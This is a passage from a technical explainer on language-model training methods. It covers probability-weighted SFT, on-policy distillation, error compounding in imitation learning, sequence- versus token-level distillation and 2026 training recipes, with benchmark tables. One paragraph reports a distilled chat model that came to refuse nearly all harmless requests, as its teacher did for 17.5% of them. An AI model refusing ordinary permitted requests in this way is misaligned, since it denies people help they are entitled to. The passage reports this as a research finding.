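The weight on the token's loss is then p(e^(c/λ) − 1) / (1 + p(e^(c/λ) − 1)), where p is the current model's probability for the token and λ = 0.3. Suppose a number in the solution has a probability of 0.05 with the problem and 0.0001 without it. At the start of training, it gets a weight of 0.30, six times its weight under DFT. A filler word with a probability of 0.6 with or without the problem gets no weight, while DFT would give it 0.6.

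Gu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 30,000 NuminaMath examples and compared the result with RL. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers sampled per problem at temperature 1.

| Training | Average accuracy | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 51.6% |
| SFT | 13.8% | 42.3% |
| DFT | 26.3% | 49.0% |
| DFT with KL penalty | 27.6% | 54.8% |
| Weights from frozen model's probabilities | 30.3% | 56.2% |
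| CIG-SFT | 31.5% | 58.6% |
| RL, GRPO | 28.0% | 56.2% |
| RL, DAPO | 30.5% | 57.7% |

DFT raised average accuracy by almost 10 points but lowered pass@16. Lowering the sampling temperature can have a similar effect, and DFT concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely, so part of its gain probably comes from sharpening. CIG-SFT improved both measures and slightly outperformed the two RL methods without sampling any answers during training.

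With only 1,000 demonstrations, CIG-SFT reached 28.9%, more than GRPO's 28.0%. This is the strongest result here for repairing SFT without RL, though it comes from one small model specialised in mathematics. So few examples probably taught the model little new mathematics, and more likely helped it use what it had learned in pretraining. The method's weight for each token still includes the factor p, the token's probability under the model, so a token with a probability near zero gets almost no weight, even if it is exactly what the demonstration should teach.

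## On-policy distillation, which keeps the sampling and drops the reward

The weighting methods in the previous section change how much each token counts, but they still train the model on prefixes it did not write. RL changes both the prefixes and the training signal. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answers, but it still has a target for every token because a teacher model supplies the target probabilities. The method therefore helps show how much of RL's benefit comes from sampling and how much from the reward.

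### A target for every token

One round of training works as follows:

1. The student samples an answer y to a prompt x.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the answer, and computes its own next-token probabilities after every prefix. This takes a single pass through the text, and the teacher generates nothing.
3. The training program measures the divergence between the two models' probabilities at each position and adds up the results.
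4. It adjusts the student to lower this sum, treating the sampled text as fixed.
5. The student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The loss is

L = E[Σₜ D(π_T(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), π_S(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))], with y drawn from π_S

where π_T is the teacher, π_S the student and D usually a KL divergence in one direction or the other. With forward KL, the gradient on the student's logits at each position is π_S − π_T. This is the SFT gradient with the teacher's whole distribution in place of the single reference token.

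Scheduled sampling also trained a model on its own prefixes, but the targets were fixed and could push the model towards "I took a walk walk". In on-policy distillation, the teacher's targets can depend on what the student wrote. After "I took a walk", the teacher would give a high probability to ending the sentence.

Suppose a student model is calculating 2 + 3 × 4 and has written "First". For the next token, it gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.02 and 0.98. The reverse KL divergence at this token is 1.68 nats. If the student then writes "add 2 and 3 to get", both models give "5" a probability close to 1, so the divergence there is close to zero. It is also close to zero at the final "20", which is wrong but follows from the earlier text. The correction therefore falls mainly on the token where the mistake began, whereas GRPO would give every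 token in the answer the same negative weight.

*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows the same pattern in a real answer. The question was about ice cubes in a frying pan, and a small student model treated it as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer. The company used only the probability of each sampled token, so the penalty is log π_S − log π_T. In the earlier arithmetic example, this is 3.40 for "add" and −0.90 for "multiply", which average to 1.68 when weighted by the student's probabilities. In software that already does RL with a KL penalty, switching to on-policy distillation can take one line of code, which replaces the reference model with the teacher.

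### Results and costs

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues tested the method on T5 models, an older family from Google, in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students 77 million to 800 million. The students had already been through SFT, because a teacher can give useful feedback only on text of reasonable quality. Averaged over student sizes, the gains from on-policy distillation were 2.1 times those from the usual distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

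One of those usual methods also matches the teacher's full probabilities at every token, but on a fixed set of texts, so the main difference in the summarisation test was who wrote the prefixes. On-policy distillation using 5% of the news articles and no reference summaries beat the fixed-text method using all the articles. On arithmetic problems, training only on the student's own solutions worked better than mixing in fixed ones. This is good evidence that sampling helps even without a reward, at least for small students.

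Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with RL. Both training runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from text generated by a teacher model.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on fixed texts | 55.0% | 90.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 90.0% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
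| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than RL with a tenth of the GPU hours, not counting those used to train the teacher. RL did not raise pass@64, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. Distillation did raise it, but only by one of AIME's 30 problems.

In a similar experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters solved 60% of the AIME 2024 problems after SFT on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts, raised this to 70%. The company estimates that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts and 9 times as much compute to reach the same score, or 30 times as much when the compute for generating the teacher's texts is included. These ratios are rough because the estimate for SFT extrapolates a trend.

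### One score or thousands of targets

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer. It carries the full bit if the model is right half the time, and 0.47 bits on average if the model is right 10% of the time, whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. On-policy distillation provides a target for each token, so a longer answer provides more information. The student learns little from many of these targets, because its predictions already match the teacher's on most tokens.

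To compare on-policy distillation with RL, Thinking Machines Lab trained a pretrained Qwen3 model on mathematics with RL for 70 steps. The lab then used the trained model to teach the original pretrained model, which reached its teacher's level in under 10 steps. Distillation also used shorter answers and smaller batches, so in total it needed 50 to 100 times less compute than the RL run.

This comparison is unusually well controlled because both models began with the same weights and ended with about the same skill. It suggests that most of the compute in RL goes to finding a good way to solve problems, and that learning the method takes little compute once another model can demonstrate it token by token. In a further test, the company trained the student on a single mathematics problem, with 256 new answers at each of 20 steps, and the student came close to the teacher's AIME score.

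However, the extra information describes the teacher's probabilities, not whether an answer is correct. If the teacher confidently gets a problem wrong, thousands of token targets will train the student to make the same mistake. An accurate check of the answer provides far less information, but it can mark the teacher's answer wrong.

### How errors compound

The theory behind on-policy distillation comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the total loss from imitation errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

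Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it is in situations that the expert's demonstrations cover. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every later step wrong too. A mistake at step t then costs about T − t further mistakes, and the total over T steps is

Σₜ ε(T − t) ≈ εT²/2

If a model makes one mistake per 10,000 steps and an answer takes 500 steps, it makes an average of 0.05 mistakes per answer when mistakes don't affect later steps. When they do, the average can rise to about 12 in the worst case.

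The usual remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced one such method, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels each situation with the right action, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. The paper tested it on steering in a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with limited loss, the total loss grows only in proportion to T. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text, with the prefix as the situation and the teacher as the expert.

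### Why 0.99^500 misleads

A popular version of the argument says that language models must fail at long answers. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun showed a slide with the formula

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers and n is the answer's length. With an error rate of 1% and 500 tokens, 0.99^500 is about 0.7%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether its two assumptions describe real systems.

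One assumption stated on the slide is that errors are independent, but in practice they may cluster in answers to hard questions. If 10% of answers have an error rate of 10% per token and the rest have no errors, the average rate is still 1%, but 90% of the answers are correct.

The formula also assumes that no error can be undone, but reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes repair theirs. If a model repairs 95% of its errors, the rate of fatal errors falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance of writing 500 tokens without one is 0.9995^500, or 78%. By the same formula, a model that solves 80% of its problems with 10,000-token answers makes about one fatal error per 45,000 tokens. Some value of e will fit any success rate at a given length, but the formula does not predict how low training can push e.

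### When imitation avoids the growth with length

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound is a worst case that ordinary likelihood training can sometimes avoid. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves this for models trained with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. The older analysis counts mistakes step by step, but the logarithmic loss measures whole answers, so a low enough excess loss limits how far the model's complete answers can differ from the expert's.

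Suppose there are M candidate models, one of which matches the expert exactly, and the learner picks the one that gives n demonstrations the highest likelihood. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ

expected reward ≥ expert's expected reward − √(2 log(M/δ) / n)

With a million candidates, 100,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, the loss of reward is at most 0.02. This bound doesn't depend on the length T because a language model uses the same weights at every position. It would depend on T if each step needed a separate model. The total reward must also be limited, since longer answers could lose more reward if every token earned some.

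Foster and colleagues checked the prediction by imitating experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. The gap between imitator and expert stayed the same or shrank slightly as the tasks got longer. In a simplified test with text, length also made little difference, though the results were less clear. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert during training can improve on this in general. They still expect such methods to help in practice, for reasons their assumptions leave out.

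The most important assumption is that the model can represent the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when it can't, as when a small student learns from a much larger teacher. The error then grows with length again. If the best possible student is at a squared distance of ε² from the teacher, next-token training may produce one at a squared distance of order ε²T, where T is the length in tokens. For 500 tokens and ε² = 0.001, the squared distance could be of order 0.5 instead of 0.001. The small models that loop because they can't tell which step comes next are plausibly an example of this.

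In the worst case, this result also applies to on-policy distillation. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up separate losses for each token can lead to growth in proportion to T, even when it trains on the learner's own text. One method avoids this growth, but it takes far too much computation to be practical. The gains that Agarwal and colleagues measured with very small students suggest that real tasks are often easier than the worst case.

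### Matching tokens or whole answers

One response would be sequence-level distillation, which matches whole answers instead of tokens by minimising the reverse KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's distributions over complete answers. In effect, this is RL with log π_T(y | x) − log π_S(y | x) as the reward. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, find that this method can fail badly.

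In their example, the student makes 15 choices between A and B, and the answer is correct only if every choice is A. The teacher gives A a probability of 0.9999 at every step unless the first choice was B. In that case the answer is already wrong, and the teacher gives each later option 50%. An untrained student also gives every option 50%, so after a first B, the student and teacher already match exactly. After a first A, the two differ by 3.9 nats at each of the 14 remaining steps, or 55 nats in total.

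The sequence-level gradient at the first token is the same as if the teacher's probability for each option were multiplied by e^(−KL), where KL is the divergence between student and teacher over the remaining tokens. This gives 0.9999 × e^(−55) for A and 0.0001 × 1 for B, which pushes the student towards B, the option the teacher almost never chooses. When the researchers trained a small network on this task with the sequence-level gradient, it first learned to start with B and corrected the mistake only after it had matched the teacher at later positions. With token-level distillation, the network learned to start with A immediately.

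Strauss and colleagues call this the future agreement bias, and it also affects ordinary chat models. They trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. After sequence-level distillation, the student refused nearly all of them, because refusals are short and formulaic and leave little room for the student and teacher to disagree. Token-level distillation moved the student's refusal rate towards the teacher's. Depending on the task, the bias can help by leading the student to a correct method that is easier for it than the teacher's.

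The direction of the KL divergence also affects how quickly the student learns tokens it considers unlikely. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.0001 while the teacher gives it 0.9. With forward KL, the gradient pushing up the token's logit is 0.90. With reverse KL, the gradient is scaled by the student's own probability and is only about 0.001. Strauss and colleagues confirmed the effect on programming tasks that required functions released after the student model. The student learned the function names quickly with forward KL and much more slowly with reverse KL. When the student was already fairly competent, reverse KL did as well or better. Dynamic fine-tuning has the same strength and weakness because it also scales updates by the model's own probability.

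### When the prefix misleads the teacher

A teacher may also give poor guidance after a prefix that it would never have written, a problem that Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call reversed exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays*. They found that teachers gave the students' tokens lower probabilities than the students did. They also found that as answers got longer, a teacher's predictions on student text drifted further from its predictions on its own text. Neither measurement proves that the guidance is bad, since a good teacher should also give a mistaken token a low probability.

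Their remedy is more convincing. The teacher scores each step of the student's reasoning and allows more deviation where it is uncertain. If a step scores too low, the program goes back to the last sound step and has the teacher continue from there. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the teacher's correction after it, so the student trains on examples of recovery. This raised average performance on reasoning tasks by about 3%.

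There may be ways to reduce exposure bias that take less compute than sampling from the student. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, trained students on the teacher's text with a mixture of two targets, the teacher's full distribution and a single token sampled from it. Adding the single token made students match the teacher less well on the teacher's prefixes but better on their own. The researchers' explanation is that the single token concentrates probability where the output must be exact, such as a plus sign in a derivation, while the full distribution preserves variety where several words would work, such as "excellent" or "great".

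Across seven pairs of models, versions of this method beat on-policy distillation and cut training compute by a factor of 9.7. Since the two targets are equivalent on average, the gain must come from finite data or the limited capacity of the student models, most of which were small. The result still seriously challenges the view that a model has to train on its own text.

### Training recipes in 2026

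Developers now combine SFT, on-policy distillation and RL, in different orders. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model built to run agents on personal computers, with a larger Meta model, Muse Spark, as its teacher. Distillation begins in pretraining, where the student learns to match Muse Spark's probabilities for the first 95% of the run. The later stages are SFT, on-policy distillation and RL, in that order. The developers also kept high-reward answers from Muse Spark's own RL runs. They found that RL consistently gave better results after on-policy distillation than directly after SFT. One likely reason is that a better student samples more correct answers for RL to reinforce.

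Other developers put distillation after RL and use it to merge several models into one. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an open model with 320 billion parameters. After SFT, its developers used RL to train specialists in different domains, then used the frozen specialists as teachers for a single student. According to VESSL AI, an AI infrastructure company that compared several laboratories' reports, DeepSeek also merged teachers into one student for DeepSeek-V4, and measured reverse KL over the whole vocabulary. Xiaomi instead used a policy-gradient version for MiMo-V2-Flash.

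In these recipes, specialist models learn skills through RL, and distillation then transfers those skills to the student. Each specialist can have its own reward and its own training problems, and the student doesn't have to repeat the specialists' trial-and-error search.

### Where the teacher comes from

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that has already been trained to do something better than the student. The loss is lowest when the two models agree, so the student learns nothing more from training past that point. The method therefore reduces only the compute needed to copy a skill that another model already has. In Thinking Machines Lab's fastest experiment, 70 steps of RL had produced the teacher.

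Adding a reward can improve a student further. Agarwal and colleagues combined distillation with RL that rewarded summaries for being consistent with the source article. The student's summaries became more consistent than those of its teacher, which had 12 times as many parameters.

Another approach is to extend the teacher's own improvement. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) compares the teacher with a reference model and treats the difference in their log-probabilities as a reward, as in DPO. Scaling this reward up by a factor λ gives the target

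π_ref · (π_T / π_ref)^λ / Z

where λ = 1 gives back the teacher. If the reference model is right 50% of the time and the teacher 80%, λ = 1.5 gives a target that is right 89% of the time. The same step would also exaggerate anything the teacher had learned wrongly.

The teacher can even be smaller than the student. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model with RL, compares its probabilities before and after that training, and combines the difference with a frozen 8-billion-parameter model to make a teacher. Each training step takes 20% longer than in ordinary on-policy distillation. RL is still necessary, but only on the smaller model.

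In self-distillation, the teacher is a version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab used this to repair a Qwen3 model that had lost some of its ability to follow instructions while learning the contents of company documents. The teacher was the model as it was before that training.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
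| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then self-distillation | 41% | 83% |

Self-distillation recovered most of the lost ability without a reward, and the model kept its new knowledge. SFT on a model's own answers did not work as well. When the company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on text the model had just written, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The expected gradient is zero at the start, as it is with a constant reward, but each batch differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so training on it changes the model a little. The fixed texts then no longer come from the current model, and SFT does not correct this drift as distillation from a frozen teacher does.

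An old copy of the model can only restore skills the model once had. To teach a new skill, the teacher needs some advantage over the student, such as extra information in its prompt. For example, a copy of the model that has seen the error message from a failed program will give higher probabilities to the right correction, and the student can learn to match those probabilities without seeing the message. Strauss and colleagues cite several 2026 methods that use on-policy distillation to learn from feedback. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Cursor also uses self-distillation to train its coding model, Composer 2.5.

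Self-distillation can also change how a model works rather than what it can do. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model learned to reason more briefly by imitating a teacher that already did, with no task reward and no loss of performance. For harder problems, the useful extra information is usually a test result, a correction or a known solution. With this information, the model doesn't need a stronger teacher, but it still needs an external way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.
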